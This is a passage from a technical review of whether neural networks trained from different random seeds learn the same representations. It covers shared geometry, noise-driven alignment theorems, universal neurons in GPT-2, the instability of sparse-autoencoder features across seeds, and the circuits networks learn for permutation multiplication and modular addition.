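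This result changes the verdict only partly. It suggests that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global structure. But a spanning tree is only partly global, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore local, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The result also doesn't restore the original claim of one shared geometry, since geometry includes distances.

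Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and even these may not be very similar to the input. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for the ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection at each size.

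*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) correctly responds that a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region as the collection grows, so at least part of the drop is an effect of scale. But on the same test, overlaps between models of the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The difference suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

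The same-modality pairs are also the closest this work comes to testing the effect of the random seed. They included two OpenLLaMA language models of different sizes and two image models trained with different methods. Even within these pairs, a large share of close neighbours differed between the two models, but changing only the seed might cause a much smaller difference.

### Why training noise might select one geometry

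Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, offer a different explanation for convergence, based on parameter symmetries. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and training noise may favour some of them. Gradient descent takes steps of finite size on random batches. To a first approximation, it therefore behaves as if it followed the smooth slope of a modified loss,

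$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\lVert\nabla L_{\mathcal B}(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L_{\mathcal B}$ the loss on one batch. The last term favours weights at which single batches have small gradients. Ziyin and colleagues call its pull an entropic force, by analogy with thermodynamics.

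Suppose the best product $ab$ is 1 in the network with two weights and output $abx$. If the labels are noisy, single batches still have nonzero gradients when $ab = 1$, and the squared length of these gradients is proportional to $a^2+b^2$. This sum is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), although both pairs compute the same function. The noise term therefore pushes the weights towards equal size and erases the initial imbalance that infinitely small steps would preserve.

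In general, the noise term breaks continuous symmetries that change the overall length of the weights, such as rescaling. It doesn't break discrete symmetries such as reordering, because swapping two units only reorders the entries of the gradient, which keeps its length the same. Rotations also keep the gradient's length, and plain gradient descent doesn't break rotational symmetry. Adam does, which is consistent with Singh's experiments.

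The proof of alignment concerns what Ziyin and colleagues call an embedded deep linear network,

$$f(x)=M_{\text{out}}\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M_{\text{in}}\,x.$$

Training changes only the matrices $W_i$. The fixed, invertible matrices $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, A and B, may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and may even receive the inputs in different encodings, as long as an invertible matrix turns one encoding into the other. The theorem assumes that

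- the labels are $y=Vx+\varepsilon$, with noise $\varepsilon$ that is independent of the input and affects every output direction;
- every layer is wide enough to carry the map $V$;
- there is no weight decay, and the learning rate is close to zero but not exactly zero;
- both networks are at the global minimum of $F$.

Then every hidden layer of A matches every hidden layer of B up to a scale factor $c$ and a rotation or reflection $R$:

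$$h_A(x)=c\,R\,h_B(x).$$

If the layers have different widths, $R$ rotates the subspace one layer uses onto the subspace the other uses. Linear CKA would be 1 for every pair of layers.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain the argument step by step. Any invertible matrix can go between two neighbouring layers without changing the function, but it does change the gradients. At the minimum of $F$, no such matrix can make the gradient term smaller. This forces the covariance of a layer's activations to be proportional to the covariance of the gradients that reach the layer. Let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ be the covariances of the inputs and the label noise, and write the singular value decomposition $\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}V\Sigma_x^{1/2}=USE^\top$. The only solution is then

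$$h(x)=c\,R\,S^{1/2}E^\top\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x.$$

Apart from $c$ and $R$, this expression contains only properties of the data. The initial weights, the fixed matrices and the layer's position no longer appear in it.

The result is fragile. Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break it, including weight decay, infinitely small training steps, information in one network's inputs that the other network doesn't get, and training that stops at a saddle point (a flat spot that isn't a minimum). The proof also describes the minimum of $F$ but doesn't show that training reaches it. In experiments, though, two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of digits became aligned in every pair of layers, in both a linear and a nonlinear version. Two ImageNet transformers of different sizes were clearly but not perfectly aligned.

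### The same function with different geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study two-layer linear networks, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, and describe every setting of the weights that minimizes the training loss. An invertible matrix between the layers can stretch the hidden activations in any direction, so they were able to find optimal weights whose hidden activations, plotted as points, outline an elephant. They also rearranged the activations of a digit-classifying ReLU network on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted class for any training image.

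The two results are compatible because Braun and colleagues study which geometries a function permits, while the alignment theorem concerns the one that a particular kind of training selects. Ziyin and Chuang also point out that almost all the weights that minimize the ordinary loss are unaligned. Braun and colleagues examine several other selection rules, some of which determine the geometry.

| What selects among the optimal weights | Does it fix the hidden geometry? |
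|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the lowest training loss | No |
| Robustness to noise in the inputs | No |
| Infinitely small training steps, no weight decay | No, it depends on the initial weights |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | Yes, up to rotation |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Yes, up to rotation |
| Gradient noise without weight decay, at the minimum of $F$ | Yes, up to rotation and scale |

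Noise in the weights adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, where $X$ holds the training inputs, and so penalizes stretched hidden layers. The effect of noise in the inputs depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so it is the same for all hidden layers that give that product. Low test error doesn't determine the geometry either. In a network with two layers of weights and equally strong, uncorrelated label noise in every output, robustness to weight noise and the entropic force lead to the same geometry.

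The table lists weight decay as fixing the geometry, yet weight decay breaks the alignment theorem. The theorem requires different kinds of models to agree, which is a stronger condition than agreement between seeds. Under weak weight decay, the geometry depends on how the inputs are encoded and on the layer's position, so a vision model and a language model would differ. Two networks that differ only in their seed have the same inputs and design, so in the linear model their corresponding layers would still agree up to a rotation.

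The linear theory predicts that networks trained from different seeds will share a geometry if noise or weight decay has had enough time to act, and will otherwise keep traces of their initial weights. Das and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they varied the scale of the initial weights in ResNets. But every network in these theorems learns a single linear map, so different seeds can't learn different features. The modular-addition networks could, and when they kept different frequencies, no rotation could make their geometries equal.

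### Which parts of a representation recur

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of their geometry 162 vision models share. They used 22,248 photographs of objects in 1,854 categories and computed how similar every pair of images was in each model's second-to-last layer. They then split each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per image, for how strongly the image belongs to that dimension. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. Because the lists all refer to the same images, the researchers could pair up the dimensions of two models one to one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners in the other models, corrected for chance by shuffling.

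Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agree only to about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the practical maximum. People who looked at the top images for a sample of the dimensions found no pattern in only 4% of the universal ones, compared with 78% of the least universal. Universal dimensions mostly grouped images by what they showed, such as food or animals. In the most universal tenth, about 78% of the variation was between object categories, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was within them.

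Removing a dimension that didn't recur across models damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. A large part of each model's geometry is therefore specific to that model, and this part is hard for people to interpret.

Universality had no reliable relation to a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models are more alike, although Huh and colleagues measured ability on a wider range of tasks and used a different index. In one controlled comparison of networks with the same design and the same images, however, those trained to recognize objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks. The second-to-last layer probably favours dimensions based on categories, because many of the 162 models learned to sort images into categories and do so close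 to that layer. But universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths.

Mahner and colleagues compared different models, not repeated runs of one model. A dimension that recurs across many designs and datasets is unlikely to depend on the seed. One that appears in a single model might depend on the seed, but it could also come from that model's design or data, in which case it would reappear in every run. Distinguishing these explanations would require training each model from several seeds.

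## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features across seeds

Most descriptions of a network's internals are about individual units or directions, such as a unit that responds to curves, and two layers can have the same geometry without sharing any of these. In 2020, Olah and colleagues speculated that analogous features, and the circuits that connect them, form in many different networks, a claim now usually called universality. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), if the claim is largely true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits to consult whenever they study a new model, but if every model is different, detailed work on one of them is much less worthwhile.

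### Matching units in image classifiers

Li and colleagues looked for matching units in their four ImageNet classifiers. They ran the validation images through two of the networks and correlated each unit in one with every unit in the same layer of the other. They then paired the units in two ways. One method matched each unit with the one it correlated with most highly, even if several units shared the same match. The other found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

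In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units without a good match rose steeply in later layers.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Correlation only detects linear relationships, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear ones, and got similar results. The two ways of pairing also agreed for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, as we would expect if the networks use different numbers of units for the same group of patterns.

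Li and colleagues next predicted a unit in one network from several units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the prediction weights to zero. On average, a fairly good prediction needed about five units in the first layer and two or three in the second. In the other three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the units were unrelated or the fitting had failed. In the fourth layer, a mild penalty lowered the error from 0.48 to 0.42, so the fit without a penalty was not the best possible.

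Finally, they grouped units from both networks by repeatedly merging those with the strongest prediction weights between them. In the first layer, most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network. Some larger groups contained four units from each, and the two sets of four spanned similar four-dimensional subspaces. Because the grouping relied on the prediction weights, it couldn't show how the networks correspond in the later layers, where most units had no partner.

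### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar search in language models. They used five copies of GPT2-medium, trained from different seeds, and recorded the activations of all 98,304 MLP neurons in each copy on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four.

With so many candidates, the best correlation will be fairly high even for unrelated networks. The researchers therefore also computed a baseline, in which they replaced the neurons of each layer in the other network with random mixtures of those neurons. If a layer merely contains the right information, without storing it in single neurons, a mixture should do about as well as a real neuron. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

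$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho^{(m)}_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho^{(m)}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the four other networks, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. A neuron whose best partners average 0.80 and whose best mixtures average 0.25 has an excess of 0.55.

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT2-small, at 4.2%. The choice of comparison copy made little difference, since an average neuron's best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. A neuron's best match in another copy tended to be at a similar depth.

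Most of the universal neurons they examined were easy to interpret and fell into a few families.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | All depths |
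| Meaning | A topic or context, such as places in Japan | Not specified |

The single-token family includes neurons that respond to an individual letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Suppression neurons for years were most active when the next token actually was a year. The researchers suggest that these neurons correct the model's confidence when a year is likely but not certain.

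Two rarer types act less directly. An entropy neuron writes a large vector that barely affects the ranking of the possible next tokens, but the final normalization divides by the vector's size, which makes the probabilities more even. Other neurons nearly switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text, from which it usually gets very little output. The evidence that these types recur is weaker, because the detailed tests covered only one or two of the trained networks.

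### What a small share of matching neurons means

The 1.3% figure counts neurons, and a feature need not line up with a single neuron, so the figure doesn't show that training from another seed produces an almost entirely different network. Suppose one network has a neuron for feature $x$, while in the other, every neuron that responds to $x$ is an equal mixture of $k$ unrelated features. The correlation between the first neuron and any of these mixtures is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four. Once the baseline is subtracted, a mixture of four can't pass the threshold, even though both networks represent $x$.

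The activation statistics fit this explanation. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as a neuron that detects one specific thing would be. The inputs to the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, which is typical of a sum of many unrelated contributions. So the method probably finds features that have a dedicated neuron in every copy and misses those spread over several neurons.

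The 1.3% also can't be compared directly with the results for image classifiers, because Li and colleagues required a correlation of 0.5, while Gurnee and colleagues required one 0.5 above a baseline.

### Two sparse autoencoders trained on one network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem well suited to comparing networks because their features aren't tied to single neurons. But SAEs also start from random weights, so two SAEs trained on different networks can learn different features even if the networks have the same ones. We therefore first need to know how much two SAEs differ when they are trained on the same network.

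Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of one MLP, using the same data in the same order and varying only the SAE's initial weights. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary, called a latent, has an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one pairing of latents between SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted two latents as a shared feature if both pairings matched them and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

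In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. The threshold for counting features as shared was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which isn't very strict, since it allows an angle of 46 degrees, but is still far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to it.

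Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model could tell which texts activated the latent with an accuracy of 0.865, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another SAE finds in the same network.

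### Dictionary size and sparsity

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared SAEs across seeds at three dictionary sizes. They trained the SAEs on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The SAEs use the TopK design, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. Two latents match if the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is at least 0.7.

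| Latents | $k$ | Latents with a match in the other seed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that match across seeds falls as the dictionary grows, but the number that match rises almost fortyfold. The largest dictionaries have far more matching features than the small ones have features in total, and they also have many that don't match.

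Size may not be the only cause of the drop, because $k$ also doubled at the last increase in size. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds falls with a larger $k$ and rises with longer training. All three sizes in the table were trained for the same number of steps, so the latents in the largest dictionary had probably converged less.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$, again varying only the SAE's initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the latents, which they call stable, had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10%, which they call unstable, had a match in at most 5%.

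Raising $k$ from 32 to 64 lowered the stable share from 62% to 52%. If the effect is similar in the Gemini model, the change in $k$ explains only part of the drop from 87.0% to 54.5%.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

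Rarity only partly explains why some latents have no counterparts. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts, but many unmatched latents were active more often than the average latent that recurred in every SAE.

More training doesn't seem to eliminate the instability either. In Gerasimov's experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE made a larger difference. With the older design, which penalizes large coefficients, only 0.3% of the features were unstable and 81% were stable. But at about the same sparsity, this SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. A more accurate reconstruction may therefore require accepting some instability.

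An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, so small early differences between its latents could affect what they become. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tracked the purity of each latent in a Pythia-160M SAE, meaning how consistently it responded to words of one part of speech. The purest tenth of latents after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, while the least pure tenth ended at 0.47. Random assignment would give 0.22. A latent's purity early in training therefore partly predicts its final purity. But purity in the very first steps predicted almost nothing, so the result doesn't show that the initial weights alone determine the outcome.

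### Many bases for one plane

When a feature from one SAE doesn't reappear in another, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activations entirely, or it may have represented it with different directions. For example, two different pairs of directions can span the same plane.

Suppose some of a network's activations are spread evenly in all directions over a plane. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. SAE A might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and SAE B directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Take the point $(1,0)$. A writes it with a single latent, because it lies exactly along A's first direction. B needs two:

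$$(1,0)=\Big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)+\Big(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

The point at 60 degrees instead takes one latent in B and two in A. Both SAEs can rebuild every point exactly with at most two latents, and neither is sparser over the whole plane. All six directions lie in that plane, but the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match.

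If most activations lay near 0, 120 and 240 degrees instead, A would usually need one latent where B needed two, so training would favour A's directions from any seed. Features are ambiguous when the data fill a subspace without concentrating along particular directions. In a plane, every pair fails to match only if the two sets are rotated relative to each other by nearly the worst possible angle. A subspace with more dimensions allows a much wider choice of directions.

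Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They made 100 true features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane, and formed each activation by adding eight of them. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features nearly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

There are signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as they did for the first SAE's. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features from one SAE's decoder vectors also worked about as well on other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds often use different directions within a shared region of activation space.

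The shared region is large, though. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features fill 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so agreement on such a subspace is much weaker evidence of shared structure than agreement on a plane would be. The researchers also don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

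Instability can also be a sign that a network has little structure to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, so a convincing description doesn't prove that a feature will recur.

### Comparing features between networks

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features of different language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Because each network has its own coordinates, they first paired features from two models by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. They then tested whether the features in one model were related to each other in a similar way to their partners in the other. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions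 in one model, their partners should do so in the other. They measured this by applying SVCCA and RSA to the decoder vectors, with paired features taking the place of shared inputs.

For middle layers of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, but random pairings scored almost zero. Agreement was sometimes even higher for features related to a single topic. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Agreement was lower for other topics, and for countries it wasn't statistically significant between two Gemma models.

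These scores apply to a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that mostly responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest examples had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained. The results show that features with recognizable counterparts have similar relations in both models, but they don't show that most features have counterparts.

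The other 80% are not necessarily specific to one model, because SAEs are unstable across seeds. Two networks that are exact rotations of each other have the same features, yet two SAEs trained on them from different seeds could match as poorly as two SAEs trained on a single network. For SAEs like those of Paulo and Belrose, that match rate would be 42% in Pythia-160M, so a rate of 35% between two networks would be close to the highest we could expect. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their mismatches may come from the limits of SAEs.

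Starting SAEs from the same seed can also make their features seem to agree more than they do. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, that all its SAEs started from the same seed. They think this is probably why an earlier study could match features between neighbouring layers. Lan's Gemma 2 SAEs also come from Gemma Scope, but the two models Lan compared have layers of different widths, so their SAEs can't have started with the same directions.

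A match is therefore more informative than a mismatch. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 latents on two embedding models from different developers, Gemini and Nemotron. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had a partner in the other SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one at a threshold of 0.5. The shared features include mechanical bearings, comments in source code and species of milkvetch. Two SAEs would probably not both find such specific features if the models didn't represent them. The 8% is best treated as a lower limit, because nobody knows how many of the other features would match if the SAEs were stable.

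Neither comparison isolates the effect of the network's seed, because the models also differ in size, design or training data. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train several SAEs on each of several networks that differ only in their seed. If SAEs trained on different networks disagreed more than SAEs trained on the same network, that would be evidence that the networks have different features.

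### How much is universal

The strong form of universality fails for neurons. Most neurons in a language model have no close counterpart in a copy trained from another seed, although a small group with clear roles recurs in every copy.

Whether a single feature reappears in other SAEs depends on how common it is. In the Gemini model, about 73% of the directions in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. In medium and large dictionaries, a randomly chosen feature that persists in this way is more frequent than a randomly chosen one that doesn't about 80% of the time. To explain this, Peng and colleagues propose that activations are sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They prove that if every activation combines only a few such features, in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary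 of the same size and sparsity can describe the activations exactly. On this view, rare features are unstable mainly because the SAEs are too small or have the wrong sparsity.

The proof assumes that small sets of features are never close to linearly dependent. Three directions in one plane are always linearly dependent, so the theorem excludes the case that Gerasimov and colleagues built into their artificial data. If real activations contain many such crowded regions, larger SAEs trained from different seeds may find the same regions but different directions within them.

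Some evidence suggests that Li and colleagues' image classifiers share subspaces, as do SAEs trained on the same language model. But two dictionaries can share a subspace even when no direction in it has the same meaning in both. A shared subspace is therefore a much weaker kind of universality for researchers who want to monitor or change one particular direction.

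## Circuits and algorithms across seeds

Two networks can share many features but combine them differently, or they can reach the same answers through different features. Researchers compare the networks' circuits to tell these cases apart. A circuit for adding two numbers, for example, would include the units that store the numbers, the units that combine them and the weights that turn the result into an answer.

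*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the same features and circuits appearing in every network trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, all the networks learn solutions from one family, but which solution a given network learns is partly arbitrary.

### Multiplying permutations

Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on a task whose possible solutions mathematicians had already catalogued. There are 120 permutations of five objects, or ways of rearranging them. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must output their product $ab$, the single permutation that has the same effect as doing $b$ and then $a$. The permutations form a group, which means roughly that any two elements have a product and every element can be undone. The numbers used in modular addition also form a group, with the sum as the product.

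A group representation assigns a square matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. (It has nothing to do with the representation in a network's layer.) On a 12-hour clock, for instance, hour $k$ can stand for a rotation by $30k$ degrees:

$$\rho(k)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos 30k^\circ & -\sin 30k^\circ\\ \sin 30k^\circ & \cos 30k^\circ\end{pmatrix}.$$

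Rotating by 5 hours and then by 9 gives the same result as rotating by 2, just as 5 + 9 = 2 on the clock. Rotating by $60k$ degrees for hour $k$ also works, but 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock then get the same rotation. Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations from which all the others can be built.

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
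2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$.

If $c$ is correct, the matrix in step 3 is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is twice the cosine of the remaining angle, so the waves in the modular-addition networks are a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

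The group of permutations of five objects has six basic representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The table gives each representation's score, calculated from the group's character table, and how many of 50 networks trained from different seeds learned it.

| Representation | Matrix size | Score of the right answer | Best wrong score | How often learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
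| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | Very often |
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 2 | Very often |
| Standard × sign | 4 | 4 | 1 | Less often |
| Two others | 5 | 5 | 1 | Less often |
| Largest | 6 | 6 | 1 | Never |

The sign is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, so by itself it leaves 60 candidates tied. Most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simple layered networks, despite having more parameters.

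In modular addition all frequencies are equally useful, so each is equally likely to be learned. Here some representations are much more likely than others, and those that best separate the right answer are not the most likely. The standard representation appeared more often than its product with the sign, although Chughtai and colleagues note that the product performs better for weights of a given size. Networks consistently learned the sign first, though it is nearly useless alone. Which features a network learns therefore seems to depend on how easy they are to learn as well as how useful they are.

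Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that weak universality holds and strong universality fails, because all the networks used the proposed algorithm but their representations varied by seed.

### Matrices or cosets?

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment for permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group is divided by a smaller group inside it. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that move the object in place 1 to place 5 form a coset.

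Two units can test whether $ab$ belongs to this coset. Suppose that $b$ moves the object in place 1 to place $m$, and that $a$ moves the object in place $m'$ to place 5. The product moves the object in place 1 to place 5 exactly when $m=m'$. If the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the first unit receives the value of $m'$ minus the value of $m$, its input is zero exactly when the product belongs to the coset. A relu also outputs zero for negative inputs, so the second unit receives the same difference with the opposite sign. Together the two units compute the absolute value of the difference, and any activity counts against the 24 permutations in the coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, identify the product.

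The two accounts are hard to distinguish by the network's outputs. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 is one less than the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. That number is also how many of these cosets $ab$ and $c$ share, so both algorithms give the candidates the same scores up to a constant.

Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly from the hidden layer's activations, but this doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices either. The answers to the 25 coset tests, arranged in a five-by-five table, already form a matrix that contains the standard representation, so a network could have $\rho(ab)$ in its activations without multiplying two matrices.

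The better evidence comes from single units and from interventions. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, Stander and colleagues found that most units received nearly constant input within each coset of some subgroup. When they replaced the relu with an absolute value, without retraining, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, as we would expect if the units were testing for zero. The matrix account does not explain this. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

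The choice of account affects what counts as a difference between seeds. Some cosets appeared in several runs but lined up with different group representations from run to run. These runs learned different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under the coset account.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports structure within the representations that both teams had missed, and proposes comparing explanations by turning each into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also prove such a bound, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof. The new account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones, which is evidence that neither earlier account was complete.

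### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition has produced a similar dispute. In both of the proposed algorithms, the network places each number on a circle, at $E_a=(\cos\omega a,\ \sin\omega a)$ with $\omega=2\pi k/p$. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles and gets the point at angle $\omega(a+b)$. The "pizza" algorithm only averages the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

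The sum determines which line through the centre the average lies on, and the difference determines how far it is from the centre. Unlike a clock, a pizza gives a weak signal for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is close to the centre. It needs other frequencies to handle those pairs.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that the pizza is often used instead of the clock in networks much like those where earlier researchers had found the clock, sometimes as several imperfect copies at once. Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers changed the networks' width and the strength of attention. The two may differ less in practice than in theory. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examined the same trained clock networks and found that their activations fill a flat disc, as those of the pizza networks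 do. The activations of a network that combined its two inputs differently formed a torus, the surface of a ring. These comparisons vary the networks' design, so they don't show that changing only the seed would turn a clock into a pizza.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits all follow one template. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can identify a number. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the cosets share only one member.

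A prime modulus has no such cosets, but a wave can stand in for them. A relu unit with a given frequency is active only for numbers near the peaks of its wave, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency favours a different set of candidates, and only the right answer does well on all of them. If the network uses $m$ random frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $r$ when

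$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2r)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $\delta=0.1$ and $r=0.9$, five frequencies are enough for $n=59$ and seven for $n=590$. Ding and colleagues' networks kept three to five frequencies for $n=59$.

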